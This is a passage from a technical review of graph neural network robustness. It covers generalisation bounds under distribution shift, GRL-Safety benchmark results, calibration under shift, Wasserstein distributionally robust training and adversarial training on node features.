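The best weights generally depend on the links, which the published formula leaves out. When a paper has neighbours, averaging dilutes its own label in the citation feature. In a group of ten papers that all link to one another, the same calculation with σ² = 1 gives a weight of 1/12 instead of 1/3. The network still relies on the unstable feature, but much less than the formula implies.

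### What the theory covers

Generalisation theory usually bounds the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its expected loss on new data. The proofs assume that the training data and the new data come from the same distribution. Otherwise, the average loss may not be close to the expected loss, even with a large training sample.

Tang and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Generalization of Graph Neural Networks*, for example, derive a bound for node classification with m labelled and u unlabelled nodes in one graph. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

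L · (m + u)^(3/2) / (m·u)

where L measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights. For Cora's 140 labelled papers out of 2,708, the fraction is 0.39. The bound assumes that a random draw decides which nodes have labels. It therefore doesn't apply to ogbn-arxiv, where the split is by date.

Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025) report in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* that the usual proof techniques don't work when the training and test distributions differ. Even the definition of the generalization gap becomes unclear, because the expected loss could be taken over either distribution. They find less theory for this case than for unshifted data, and they judge most of the bounds they review to be vacuous, meaning too loose to be informative about real networks. Many of these bounds also depend on the graph only through simple quantities, such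 as the largest number of links at any node.

Wang, Cerviño and Ribeiro (2024), in *Generalization of Graph Neural Networks is Robust to Model Mismatch*, do prove a bound for shifted data, by assuming that the graph has a geometric origin. The nodes are random points on a smooth surface of dimension d, called a manifold, and two nodes have a link if they are less than a distance r apart. The features and the correct outputs are functions on the surface. The test data come from a deformed surface, on which each point has moved by at most γ and the local stretching is also at most γ. For N training nodes, the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on the deformed surface is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

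C₁ · r/√N + C₂ · √(log(1/δ))/N + C₃ · (log N / N)^(1/d) + C₄ · γ

The first three terms shrink as the training graph grows, but the mismatch term, C₄γ, does not. The third term shrinks very slowly if the surface has many dimensions. With d = 10, going from 2,841 to 90,941 nodes lowers (log N / N)^(1/d) only from 0.56 to 0.41.

The proof requires several kinds of smoothness. The correct output must change gradually along the surface, the input must not contain very rapid variations, and the loss must not change faster than the prediction. The network's filters, which play the role of the GCN's averaging step, must also respond weakly to features that differ sharply between linked nodes. Smoother filters make C₄ smaller but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, they also make it harder for the network to tell such sharp patterns apart. This would reduce accuracy on heterophilous graphs, where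 the difference between a node and its neighbours can identify the node's class.

They test the bound's predictions on ogbn-arxiv by training GCNs on the original graph, then zeroing a random share of the feature values or deleting a random share of the links. The gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the perturbed test data grows with the size of the perturbation and with the number of layers and hidden units. It falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training nodes.

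These trends agree with the theorem but are weak evidence for it. Wang and colleagues split the training set into as many as 1,024 parts, which leaves about 89 nodes in each. A network can nearly memorise so few nodes, so its gap would be large even without any shift, and much of the improvement with more nodes may just be reduced overfitting. The experiment also uses cross-entropy loss, which Wang and colleagues don't list among the losses that meet the theorem's conditions. Finally, citations don't depend on a distance between papers in the way the model assumes.

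Random deletion is also a mild shift. It gives nodes fewer neighbours but leaves the expected share of same-class links unchanged, so the experiment doesn't include the reversal that made the classifier in the first example worse than chance.

### Why a bound and a large loss can both be right

Wang and colleagues' bound lets the error grow at most in proportion to γ. If γ is much smaller than the linking distance r, the deformation can only add or remove links between points that were already almost exactly r apart, so most nodes keep most of their neighbours. Turning eight same-class neighbours into four would require many points to move by a distance comparable to r, and C₄γ may then be too large for the bound to be useful. The theorem also assumes that the correct output is a fixed, smooth function on the surface, so it doesn't cover environments in which the relation between the label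 and a feature such as the citation count changes.

The ten-neighbour classifier has a similar bound. If h is the share of same-class neighbours, treated as continuous, the accuracy is Φ(√10 · (2h − 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The slope of this curve is at most about 2.5, so changing h by one percentage point changes the accuracy by at most about 2.5 points. If h falls from 0.80 to 0.78, the bound limits the loss to about 5 points, and the actual loss is 0.9. If h falls from 0.80 to 0.40, the bound is 101 points, which is uninformative because accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points. The actual loss is 71 points.

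## How large are the losses under realistic shifts and under random noise?

A GNN can lose very little accuracy when random noise swamps its input features, but ten percentage points or more on papers published a few years after its training data. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, using two of the five parts of the GRL-Safety benchmark. One part corrupts the inputs, and the other tests methods under distribution shift.

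The benchmark compares twelve methods on 25 graphs, which include citation networks, shopping sites and molecules. Each node has a text, such as a paper's abstract or an atom's symbol, which the language model Sentence-BERT converts into 768 numerical features. Five of the methods (GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE, DeepWalk and Node2vec) train from scratch on each graph. DeepWalk and Node2vec ignore the features and describe each node by random walks along the links.

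The remaining seven methods first pre-train on a shared set of nine graphs. BGRL and GraphMAE do this without labels. GFT, GIT, UniGraph2, OFA and LLaGA are graph foundation models, designed to work across many fields and tasks. OFA adds a node for each class and predicts which of these nodes a paper should link to. LLaGA converts a node's neighbourhood into input for a language model.

### Strong random noise

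For the noise test, Guo and colleagues trained each method on clean features, froze its weights and then changed every feature of every node:

x_noisy = x + σ_rel · s ⊙ ε

Here s is the vector of each feature's standard deviation over the training data, ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Features that vary little therefore get little noise. The scale σ_rel ranged from 0.1 to 2. At 2, the noise has four times the variance of the original feature, so it makes up about 80% of the noisy feature's variance. In a separate test, they deleted up to half of the links at random.

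The table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, for six of the methods at the strongest settings. The average covers CiteSeer, PubMed, DBLP (a citation network) and WikiCS (a graph of Wikipedia articles).

| Method | Feature noise | Half of the links deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 1.29 | 1.51 |
| UniGraph2 | 5.23 | 1.42 |
| GIT | 9.47 | 3.00 |
| OFA | 11.98 | 5.89 |
| DeepWalk | uses no features | 9.63 |
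| Node2vec | uses no features | 9.84 |

GAT still classified 74.0% of the nodes correctly under the strongest feature noise. Guo and colleagues describe many of the supervised and self-supervised networks as similarly stable. GAT lost about the same amount of accuracy on all four graphs, although a CiteSeer paper has fewer than three links on average and a WikiCS article has about 37. Averaging over neighbours therefore can't be the main protection against the noise. More likely, the noise largely cancels in the sum over 768 features.

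GIT's losses varied much more. Under feature noise it reached 73.5% on PubMed but only 49.9% on CiteSeer. Deleting half of the links in CiteSeer left it at 61.5%.

GRL-Safety doesn't test adaptive attacks, and GAT's stability under random noise doesn't extend to them. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, deliberately chosen edits to 1% of Cora's nodes lowered GAT's accuracy by more than 30 points.

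### Nodes with few links

To create a degree shift, Guo and colleagues ranked each graph's labelled nodes by their number of links. They trained on the top 60%, validated on the next 20% and tested on the bottom 20%. They measured the loss as accuracy on high-degree nodes minus accuracy on this bottom group. GraphMAE had the smallest average loss over six graphs, at 6.75 points. DeepWalk and Node2vec, which use only the links, lost the most. Node2vec's accuracy on DBLP fell from 76.2% to 43.9%.

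The loss also depends heavily on the graph, as GraphSAGE's results on five graphs of books and other products show.

| Graph | High-degree nodes (%) | Low-degree nodes (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SportsFit | 92.9 | 77.5 | 15.4 |
| BookChild | 60.9 | 45.5 | 15.4 |
| ElePhoto | 84.8 | 71.5 | 13.3 |
| BookHis | 84.8 | 82.6 | 2.2 |
| AmazonRatings | 41.3 | 44.2 | −2.9 |

On BookHis, all ten methods that use features lost between 1.9 and 4.0 points. The size of the loss can therefore depend more on the graph than on which of these methods is used.

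Part of the loss may come from the test nodes' low degree rather than from the training data, because nodes with few neighbours give any classifier less evidence. Training a second network on low-degree nodes and testing it on the same bottom 20% would separate the two causes. The benchmark has no such control, but its fairness test is a rough substitute. In that test, Guo and colleagues trained the methods on the usual splits and compared the best-connected fifth of the test nodes with the least-connected fifth.

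GFT's accuracy differed between these two groups by 14.58 points on WikiCS and 3.62 points on ElePhoto. The WikiCS gap is about as large as the losses of OFA and LLaGA under the degree shift on that graph (14.77 and 14.86 points), so its low-degree nodes may be hard to classify even without the shift. On ElePhoto, the gap is much smaller than GraphSAGE's 13.3-point loss, which suggests that training only on well-connected nodes caused most of that loss. The comparison is crude because the methods differ and the groups are defined differently.

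### Newer papers and later transactions

For the temporal shift, Guo and colleagues trained on arXiv papers from 2010 or earlier and tested on papers from 2017 onwards. OFA lost the least, 9.61 points. The loss was only 1.8 points with Hu and colleagues' date split, but the gap between their training and test papers was much shorter.

OFA's lead may partly come from its pre-training. The arXiv graph is one of the nine pre-training graphs, and the description of pre-training doesn't mention removing the later papers used for testing. If those papers stayed in, all seven pre-trained methods had already processed their texts and citations. OFA pre-trains on classification tasks, so it may also have seen some of their labels.

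In *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested networks with ordinary training on papers from several periods. After training on arXiv papers from before 2011, GraphSAGE correctly classified 42.6% of papers from 2014–2016, 40.5% from 2016–2018 and 37.2% from 2018–2020. GAT's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 43.4% to 37.8%. Both started far below the 71.7% that Hu and colleagues' GCN reached, but the training set for GraphSAGE and GAT was smaller as well as older, so age alone doesn't explain their low scores.

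The decline was less regular on Elliptic, a network of Bitcoin transactions in which the task is to find illicit ones. GraphSAGE's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, fell from 91.7% in the first of nine test periods to 73.6% in the fourth. It rose to 80.7% in the seventh, then fell to 49.0% in the ninth.

In that last period, every method in Hao and colleagues' comparison had an F1 score between 47% and 51%. If that score is an average over the two classes, a network that labeled every transaction legitimate would score about 49% when illicit transactions are rare. The networks may therefore have almost entirely stopped detecting illicit transactions.

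Hao and colleagues also trained networks on German Twitch users and tested them on users from five other regions. A GCN averaged a ROC-AUC of 51.9, barely above the 50 expected from guessing, while the deeper GCNII averaged 59.4 with the same ordinary training. Without a score on held-out German users, the GCN's low score could reflect either a large loss from the shift or a task that is hard everywhere.

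### Molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds

Guo and colleagues measured scaffold shift on two molecular datasets by comparing a random split with a scaffold split, each with 80% of the molecules for training. BACE labels molecules by whether they inhibit an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, and Tox21 covers 12 toxicity tests. The table gives ROC-AUC scores.

| Method | BACE random | BACE scaffold | Loss | Tox21 random | Tox21 scaffold | Loss |
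|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 64.5 | 52.1 | 12.3 | 78.5 | 72.5 | 5.9 |
| GAT | 62.9 | 48.1 | 14.7 | 78.6 | 71.2 | 7.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 66.7 | 56.9 | 9.7 | 80.9 | 74.9 | 6.0 |
| BGRL | 85.3 | 61.7 | 23.6 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 6.4 |
| GraphMAE | 76.5 | 54.3 | 22.2 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 7.4 |
| GFT | 70.0 | 54.3 | 15.7 | 80.8 | 73.4 | 7.5 |
| GIT | 82.8 | 65.2 | 17.5 | 83.0 | 76.0 | 6.9 |
| UniGraph2 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 11.7 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 5.4 |
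| OFA | 84.0 | 66.6 | 17.3 | 81.8 | 75.5 | 6.3 |
| LLaGA | 79.0 | 56.0 | 23.0 | 79.8 | 73.6 | 6.2 |

BGRL scores highest on the random BACE split and loses the most when the split is by scaffold instead. A random split puts molecules that closely resemble the training molecules into the test set, and a method that is good at exploiting this resemblance loses that advantage under a scaffold split.

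A method with a small loss isn't necessarily the better choice. On BACE, GraphSAGE loses the fewest points, but OFA still scores almost ten points higher on new scaffolds. GraphSAGE's score on the random split is only 16.7 points above guessing, and it loses 59% of that margin, while OFA loses 51% of its own margin and BGRL loses 67%. On Tox21, UniGraph2 has the smallest loss but also the lowest scores on both splits.

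Differences of a point or two on BACE mean little. The dataset has only about 1,500 molecules, so the test set has about 150, and chance could shift a score by four or five points. The five runs per method don't capture this uncertainty, because they vary the initial weights but keep the same test molecules.

### Why no method leads throughout

OFA has the smallest loss on newer arXiv papers, but it loses 12 points under feature noise. Guo and colleagues conclude that a method's reliability depends on which part of the graph it relies on and whether that part fails. This explains well why DeepWalk and Node2vec do badly whenever links are missing or scarce.

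The explanation is harder to check for the foundation models, which differ in architecture, pre-training task and prediction step. OFA, for instance, has seven layers, while most of the others have two. The benchmark compares complete methods, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of these choices.

Pre-training on many graphs doesn't ensure an advantage under a particular shift. On the low-degree arXiv papers, BGRL and GraphMAE reached 64.6% and 63.6%, while the four foundation models with results there scored between 58.0% and 62.5%. GFT fell 17.9 points, from 75.9% on the high-degree papers to 58.0% on the low-degree ones.

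In results from Guo and colleagues, the ranking of methods can change between two datasets with the same kind of shift. This suggests that choosing a method by the expected shift, as they advise, isn't enough. In one of their tests on knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts, the methods had to rank entities that were absent from training. The score is the average of 1/rank of the correct answer. On the WN18RR dataset, BGRL came first with 0.231 and OFA scored 0.075. On FB15K237, OFA came first with 0.186 and BGRL scored 0.088.

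### When confidence stops matching accuracy

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. An ECE of 0.2 means an average gap of 20 percentage points.

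GRL-Safety doesn't measure calibration, but *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) analyses it for a classifier like the earlier one that averages the features of ten neighbours. Suppose the scores of class A nodes are normally distributed with mean m and variance s², and those of class B nodes with mean −m and the same variance. At a score of t, the true odds in favour of A are e^(κt), where κ = 2m/s². The network predicts odds of e^t, so the true odds are the predicted odds raised to the power κ.

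Calibrating the network on the training graph makes κ equal to 1 there. If h_s and h_t are the shares of same-class neighbours in the training and test graphs, then on the test graph

κ = (2h_t − 1)(1 + 4h_s(1 − h_s)ρ) / [ (2h_s − 1)(1 + 4h_t(1 − h_t)ρ) ]

where ρ measures how well the features separate the classes. In the ten-neighbour example, ρ is 1. If the share of same-class neighbours falls from 0.8 to 0.6, κ falls to 0.28. A stated confidence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then corresponds to true odds of about 1.8 to 1, or 65% accuracy. If the share rises to 0.9, the same predictions are right 97% of the time and the network is under-confident. At 0.4, κ is negative, and the more confident a prediction is, the more likely it is to be wrong.

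In this model, adding random noise to the features always lowers κ. In the example, doubling the noise variance lowers κ to 0.62, and predictions made with 90% confidence are then right about 80% of the time.

Bahi's conclusion that κ doesn't depend on the number of links holds only if nodes have equally many links in the training and test graphs. The variance s² is inversely proportional to a node's number of links, so halving that number also halves κ. A network calibrated on well-connected nodes should therefore be over-confident on nodes with few links, as in the benchmark's degree shift.

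Dividing all scores by a temperature of 1/κ restores calibration without changing any predicted class. In simulations, the predicted temperatures correlated at 0.99 with the best ones, but the simulated graphs satisfied the theory's assumptions. Bahi also added random noise to the features of five real graphs. The classifier was a logistic regression on features averaged over neighbourhoods of several sizes. The table shows the ECE, in percentage points, for four ways of setting the temperature.

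| Graph | Homophily | No correction | Set on training graph | Set without test labels | Set with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.05 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 43.2 | 2.4 |
| tolokers | 0.59 | 13.2 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| minesweeper | 0.68 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| questions | 0.84 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

One temperature for the whole graph is enough for calibration if test labels are available, but they usually aren't. Bahi's STAC method, which doesn't need test labels, estimates accuracy on the test graph and sets the temperature so that average confidence matches the estimate. On amazon-ratings it estimated 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, and the resulting ECE was almost exactly that 43-point difference. A temperature set on the training graph gave a lower calibration error than STAC on four of the five graphs,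 although Bahi argues that this approach fails under shift.

Adding more noise pushed the models towards over-confidence on every graph, as the theory predicts. On roman-empire, average confidence started 7 points below accuracy and ended 57 points above it, so a little noise would have improved calibration.

Random noise poorly represents realistic shifts, such as testing on newer papers or a new region, where the relation between features and labels may also change. Bahi's other test, which rewired links at random, is just as artificial. With 75% of the links rewired, the expected calibration error on the minesweeper dataset rose from 7 to 14 points. Calibration on the questions and tolokers datasets hardly changed, because most of their nodes belong to one class, so random links still mostly join nodes with the same label.

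## Can one training objective guard against both feature perturbation and distribution shift?

A single training objective can guard against both problems if the features change by a limited amount on average and the links and labels stay the same. Distributionally robust training minimises the loss on the worst data distribution within a set distance of the training data. The distributions within that distance can include those produced by an attack and those produced by an accidental shift of the same size. Sadeghi and colleagues applied this idea to GNNs in 2021, building on a method for neural networks in general from Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017).

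### The worst distribution within a ball

In Sadeghi and colleagues' formulation, each data point is a whole feature matrix X_s with its labels y_s, such as one snapshot of the measurements across a power grid. All snapshots have the same links A. Moving a data point from X to X′ has a transport cost,

c(X, X′) = ‖X − X′‖_F²

which is the sum of the squared changes to all entries. To compare two distributions P and Q, one pairs up their data points in the cheapest way and takes the average cost, W_c(P, Q). The distributions with a cost of at most ρ from the training data P̂ form a Wasserstein ball. The training problem is

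min over θ of max over P with W_c(P, P̂) ≤ ρ of E_P[ loss(f_θ(A, X), y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. If the test distribution lies inside the ball, its expected loss can't exceed this maximum, whether an attacker or a drifting sensor changed the features.

### Replacing the distributions with one number

The maximum runs over infinitely many distributions, but under mild conditions it equals a minimum over a single multiplier γ:

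min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + (1/S) Σ_s max over ξ of [ loss(f_θ(A, ξ), y_s) − γ c(X_s, ξ) ] }

Here S is the number of data points and γ acts as a price per unit of squared change. The search over distributions becomes a separate problem for each data point, which is to find the perturbed input ξ that raises the loss most after paying the price. Training repeats three steps:

1. For each data point in a batch, find the ξ that maximises the penalised loss.
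2. Adjust the weights θ to lower the loss at these perturbed inputs.
3. Adjust γ. If the perturbations cost less than ρ on average, γ falls, which allows larger perturbations in the next round. If they cost more, γ rises.

Consider one data point and a model that predicts wx, with w = 1 and a residual of 0.5. The clean squared loss is 0.25. Shifting x by s gives a penalised loss of

(0.5 + s)² − γs²

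For γ = 2, the penalised loss is largest at s = 0.5, where the loss of 1 minus the penalty of 0.5 gives 0.5. With ρ = 0.25, the expression to be minimised over γ is 2 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 1. The direct calculation gives the same result, because a budget of 0.25 allows a shift of 0.5, and (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1. Setting γ to 1.5 or 3 gives 1.125. Any γ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but only the minimising γ gives the exact value.

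For a general weight w, the coefficient of s² in the penalised loss is w² − γ. If γ is smaller than w², the loss grows without limit as the shift grows, so the maximum is infinite. If γ equals w², the squared terms cancel, but the remaining linear term still grows without limit unless the residual is zero. A finite maximum is therefore guaranteed only when γ exceeds w².

Sadeghi and colleagues therefore keep γ above a fixed floor. If the floor is too high, the network trains on weaker perturbations than ρ allows. In the example, a floor of 3 limits the shift to 0.25, which uses only a quarter of the squared budget. Sinha and colleagues fix γ for the whole of training and give up control of ρ. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) points out that a fixed multiplier may be optimal for some budget but is not guaranteed to be close to optimal for the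 intended one.

### Why ReLU weakens the guarantee

The first training step is easy if the penalised loss has a single peak, because gradient ascent then finds it. Sinha and colleagues prove that a large enough γ ensures a single peak when the loss is smooth in the inputs (its slope never jumps). They report that training under this condition takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

ReLU networks aren't smooth, so the penalised loss can have more than one peak however large γ is. For example, if the correct output at x = 0 is −1, the small ReLU network from earlier that outputs |x| has penalised loss (|ξ| + 1)² − γξ². For every γ above 1, this has two equally high peaks, at ξ = ±1/(γ − 1), and gradient ascent from x = 0 could end at either peak or stay at the kink between them. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard in general,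 and they recommend smooth replacements for ReLU. Sadeghi and colleagues' algorithm also relies on there being a single peak, but their GNN uses ReLU.

### An average budget compared with a limit per input

Adversarial training usually applies the same limit to every input's shift, while a Wasserstein ball limits only the average over all inputs. Suppose a linear model with weight w = 1 has residuals of 0.7 and 0.1 on two data points. If an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.5, the squared losses become 1.44 and 0.36, which average 0.90. If only the average squared shift is limited, to 0.25, the attacker does best by shifting the inputs by 0.7 and 0.1. The losses are then 1.96 and 0.04, which average 1.00.

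Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that an attacker on a classifier who is limited only by average perturbation size can make small changes to inputs near the decision boundary and larger changes to inputs farther away. Suppose four inputs lie at distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 from the boundary. If each perturbation is limited to 0.25, the attacker can flip two of them. If the average squared perturbation is limited to 0.25² instead, the squared perturbations can total 0.25, and the attacker can flip three inputs because that requires only 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.11.

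Adversarial training with a fixed limit on each input's perturbation is a special case of distributionally robust training, which minimizes the worst-case loss over all distributions within a set distance of the data distribution. If that distance is the largest movement of any data point instead of the average movement, the worst-case loss equals the average loss after attacking each input separately. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) both prove this. The 2018 paper also shows that the worst-case loss is at least as high when the same limit applies only to the average movement, so an upper bound on that loss also covers an attacker with a fixed limit per input.

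A guarantee about average loss can still allow a very large error in one prediction. With 800 data points and ρ = 0.25, the total squared budget is 200, and an attacker could use all of it on one input. In the example with a residual of 0.5, this would shift that input by 14.1 and raise its squared loss from 0.25 to 214. The average loss would rise only to 0.52, well below the worst-case average of 1.

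If the training data are a single graph, such as Cora, there is only one data point to average over, so the budget limits the expected total squared change to the whole graph. This is much like the budget in Mafi and colleagues' whole-graph attack, where the norm limit of 10 corresponds to ρ = 100.

### How the objective changes the weights

For a linear model with squared loss, the worst-case loss over the ball is

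(√MSE + √ρ · ‖w‖)²

where MSE is the mean squared error on clean data and ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The second term penalises large weights. Suppose there is one input with a mean square of 1, and ordinary training finds w = 1 with an MSE of 0.25. With ρ = 0.25, robust training lowers w to 0.71. The worst-case loss falls from 1 to 0.87, but the clean MSE rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

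Bai and colleagues derive a similar result for neural networks when the budget is small. With a squared cost, the worst-case loss exceeds the ordinary loss by about √ρ times the root mean square slope of the loss with respect to the inputs. Robust training therefore makes the network less sensitive to its inputs in general, without needing examples of the shift.

### The 118-bus experiment

Sadeghi and colleagues tested their method on a standard 118-bus model of a power grid. They fed real electricity demand from a 2012 forecasting competition into a power-flow solver to generate 1,000 pairs of measurements and true voltages, and used 80% of the pairs for training. The task was to estimate voltage magnitudes from the active and reactive power entering or leaving each bus, with a little random noise added. They compared a small GNN with two plain feed-forward networks, of six and eight layers,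 and a "prox-linear" network whose layers imitate the steps of a conventional solver.

For the perturbed test, they set ρ = 10 and changed the test inputs within the ball to maximize the expected loss. This budget would move each input by about 0.21 if spread evenly over all 236. The paper doesn't give the scale of the inputs, so it is hard to judge whether that is a large change. The true voltages stayed the same, as they would if an attacker falsified the measurements.

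Sadeghi and colleagues report that the robust GNN came closest to the true voltages, but they support this only with curves for two buses on clean data and two others on perturbed data. The same experiment appears in Sadeghi's (2021) dissertation, *Robust, Deep, and Reinforcement Learning for Management of Communication and Power Networks*, and neither work includes a table of errors for it.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of robust training, because none of the baselines is the same GNN with ordinary training. The robust GNN was already the most accurate on clean data, so its advantage on perturbed data could come entirely from its use of the grid's links. The perturbed inputs came from the ball that the network was trained for, which is the most favourable test of the method. The experiment includes no natural shift, such as training on summer demand and testing on winter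 demand.

*Gauss-Newton Unrolled Neural Networks and Data-driven Priors for Regularized PSSE with Robustness* (Yang, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment on the same grid, using a larger network that contains a GNN, with γ fixed at 0.13. It again shows only curves and includes no results for an ordinarily trained version of the network under attack.

In that experiment, Yang and colleagues perturbed each input with a single gradient step in both training and testing. A squared transport cost has zero slope at the starting point, so γ does not affect a single step taken from there. In the example with a residual of 0.5, the slope at s = 0 is 1 for any γ. The step size alone therefore determined the size of the training perturbations, and the method amounted to adversarial training with a one-step attack.

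### Shifts that the ball leaves out

The transport cost counts only changes to features, so it would not count the change in the earlier ten-neighbour example, where changing the links alone cut accuracy from 97% to 26%. It also can't compare graphs of different sizes, because it subtracts one feature matrix from another entry by entry.

Labels also limit the guarantee, because each perturbed input keeps its original label. This is equivalent to placing examples with different labels infinitely far apart. If a training set is half class A and half class B, a test set with 60% class A is infinitely far from it, even if every paper in it resembles the training papers. The restriction is more severe when the labels are voltages. A heatwave that pushes voltages below any in the training data produces a distribution outside the ball for every ρ. Even ordinary new data contain voltages that don't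 exactly match the training values, so extending the guarantee to them takes a separate statistical argument. Bai and colleagues note that regression would need a different distance.

Robust training can even increase a network's reliance on an unstable feature. In the earlier citation example, for papers without neighbours and σ² = 1, ordinary training gives a weight of 2/3 to the venue, a stable predictor, and 1/3 to the citation count, an unstable one. If the venue varies so much that the two weights must add up to about 1, the penalty on ‖w‖ favours two similar weights over one large one, so robust training shifts weight from the venue to the citation count.

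With ρ = 0.25, the weight of the citation count rises from 0.33 to 0.38. In a new environment with ε = 4, the mean squared error increases from 2.3 to 2.8, compared with 1 for a model that uses only the venue. A larger ρ would increase the error further because it pushes both weights closer to 1/2.

A different transport cost fixes the problem. If the cost of changing the venue is infinite, so that only the citation count can move, the same budget lowers the citation weight to 0.19 and the error in the new environment to 1.3. Sinha and colleagues' framework allows such costs, but choosing one requires knowing in advance which features are likely to shift.

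### Later variants for noisy graphs

Chen, Ding and Zhu (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robust Learning on Noisy Graphs*, place the balls, one per class, around the node vectors that a GNN computes. Their method, DRGL, finds the class distributions within these balls that are hardest to tell apart and trains the GNN to separate them. A node's computed vector depends on its links as well as its features, so this version can cover some link errors. However, the radius no longer corresponds to a particular number of edits or amount of noise.

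Chen and colleagues compared robust and ordinary training on the same architectures, which the power-grid studies did not do. They trained on five labelled papers per class and added random Gaussian noise of one or two standard deviations to the features. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over three runs. They report no GAT results without noise.

| Graph | Noise (standard deviations) | GCN, ordinary | GCN, DRGL | GAT, ordinary | GAT, DRGL |
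|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0 | 63.5 | 66.1 | – | – |
| Cora | 1 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 67.8 |
| Cora | 2 | 52.4 | 54.4 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| CiteSeer | 0 | 45.4 | 49.8 | – | – |
| CiteSeer | 1 | 37.8 | 39.8 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| CiteSeer | 2 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| PubMed | 0 | 67.1 | 67.8 | – | – |
| PubMed | 1 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.7 | 64.6 |
| PubMed | 2 | 57.8 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 59.8 |

Under noise, DRGL adds an average of 1.7 points to the GCN's accuracy and 0.7 points to GAT's. Without noise, it adds 2.6 points to the GCN's, so much of the benefit may come from better learning with few labels. Chen and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varied between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. For example, the ordinary GCN scores higher on Cora with mild noise than with none. On CiteSeer, switching from a GCN to GAT changes accuracy far more than robust training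 does.

The results for incorrect links are mixed. When Chen and colleagues added random links equal to 20% or 50% of the existing ones, GAT with DRGL did worse than ordinary GAT in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.9 points, although they describe this as a moderate improvement. They did not test deliberate attacks.

*Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026) treats the links as unknown and estimates them from several datasets. It centres a Wasserstein ball on a kind of average of the datasets' distributions and chooses the graph that performs best under the worst distribution in the ball. This accounts for uncertainty about which links exist when building the graph, but it doesn't train a GNN to handle links that change later.

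### Is an attack just a special case of shift?

In *Test-Time Adaptation of Graph Neural Networks under Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that an adversarial attack is a distribution shift with a particular direction. They conclude that ProGTA, their method for adapting a network to a shifted test graph, should also protect against attacks. The definition is sound because editing test inputs changes their distribution, but it does not follow that a remedy for shift also works against attacks.

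The feature in the ten-neighbour example has a mean of +1 in class A and −1 in class B, and a classifier that uses only its sign is right 84% of the time. Two different changes to this feature can each move every value by 0.5 and so have the same transport cost.

| Change | Accuracy of the old classifier (%) | Best possible accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 84 |
| A faulty sensor adds 0.5 to every value | 81 | 84 |
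| An attacker moves every value towards the other class | 69 | 69 |

Both changes lie in the same Wasserstein ball, but the attack lowers accuracy by 15 points and the sensor fault lowers it by 3. Adaptation can repair the fault by subtracting 0.5 from every value. ProGTA, for instance, matches the mean and covariance of the test graph's node vectors to those from training. This doesn't change the predictions under the attack, because the overall mean is still zero and rescaling the values doesn't change their signs. No other classifier could do better, because the attack has made the classes overlap more.

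The example also shows why attacks don't fit exactly into the usual categories of shift. Wu and colleagues compare attacks with concept shift, which they define as a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same. The attack in the example changes P(x) by narrowing the feature's distribution, and it changes P(y | x) by lowering the chance that a value of 1 belongs to class A from 88% to 73%.

Real networks often make errors that a better classifier would avoid, so adaptation may undo some of the damage from an attack. But unlike a natural shift, an attacker can respond to the defence by recomputing the edits for the adapted network. Wu and colleagues tested ProGTA against PR-BCD, an attack that changes links rather than features, and they don't describe trying to design the attack around the adaptation.

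## Which training methods and architectures make a network less sensitive to feature changes?

Adversarial training attacks the network throughout training and adjusts its weights to resist. Other methods change the architecture, either by limiting how much each layer can magnify a change in its input or by giving less weight to a node's own features when they look unusual. Most of these methods raise accuracy under the attacks they were tested against, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the test.

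### Training on attacked features

Adversarial training on node features solves

min over θ of max over ‖ΔX‖_F ≤ δ of loss( f_θ(A, X + ΔX), y )

where θ stands for the weights and δ for the budget. Unlike the Wasserstein ball, this puts a fixed limit on each attack. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Inner ascent: hold the weights fixed and change the features, usually with several steps of PGD, to raise the loss.
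2. Outer descent: hold the changed features fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.

The loop then starts again with the original features, because the updated weights are vulnerable to different feature changes. With an inner search of 40 steps, each weight update takes about 40 times as much computation.

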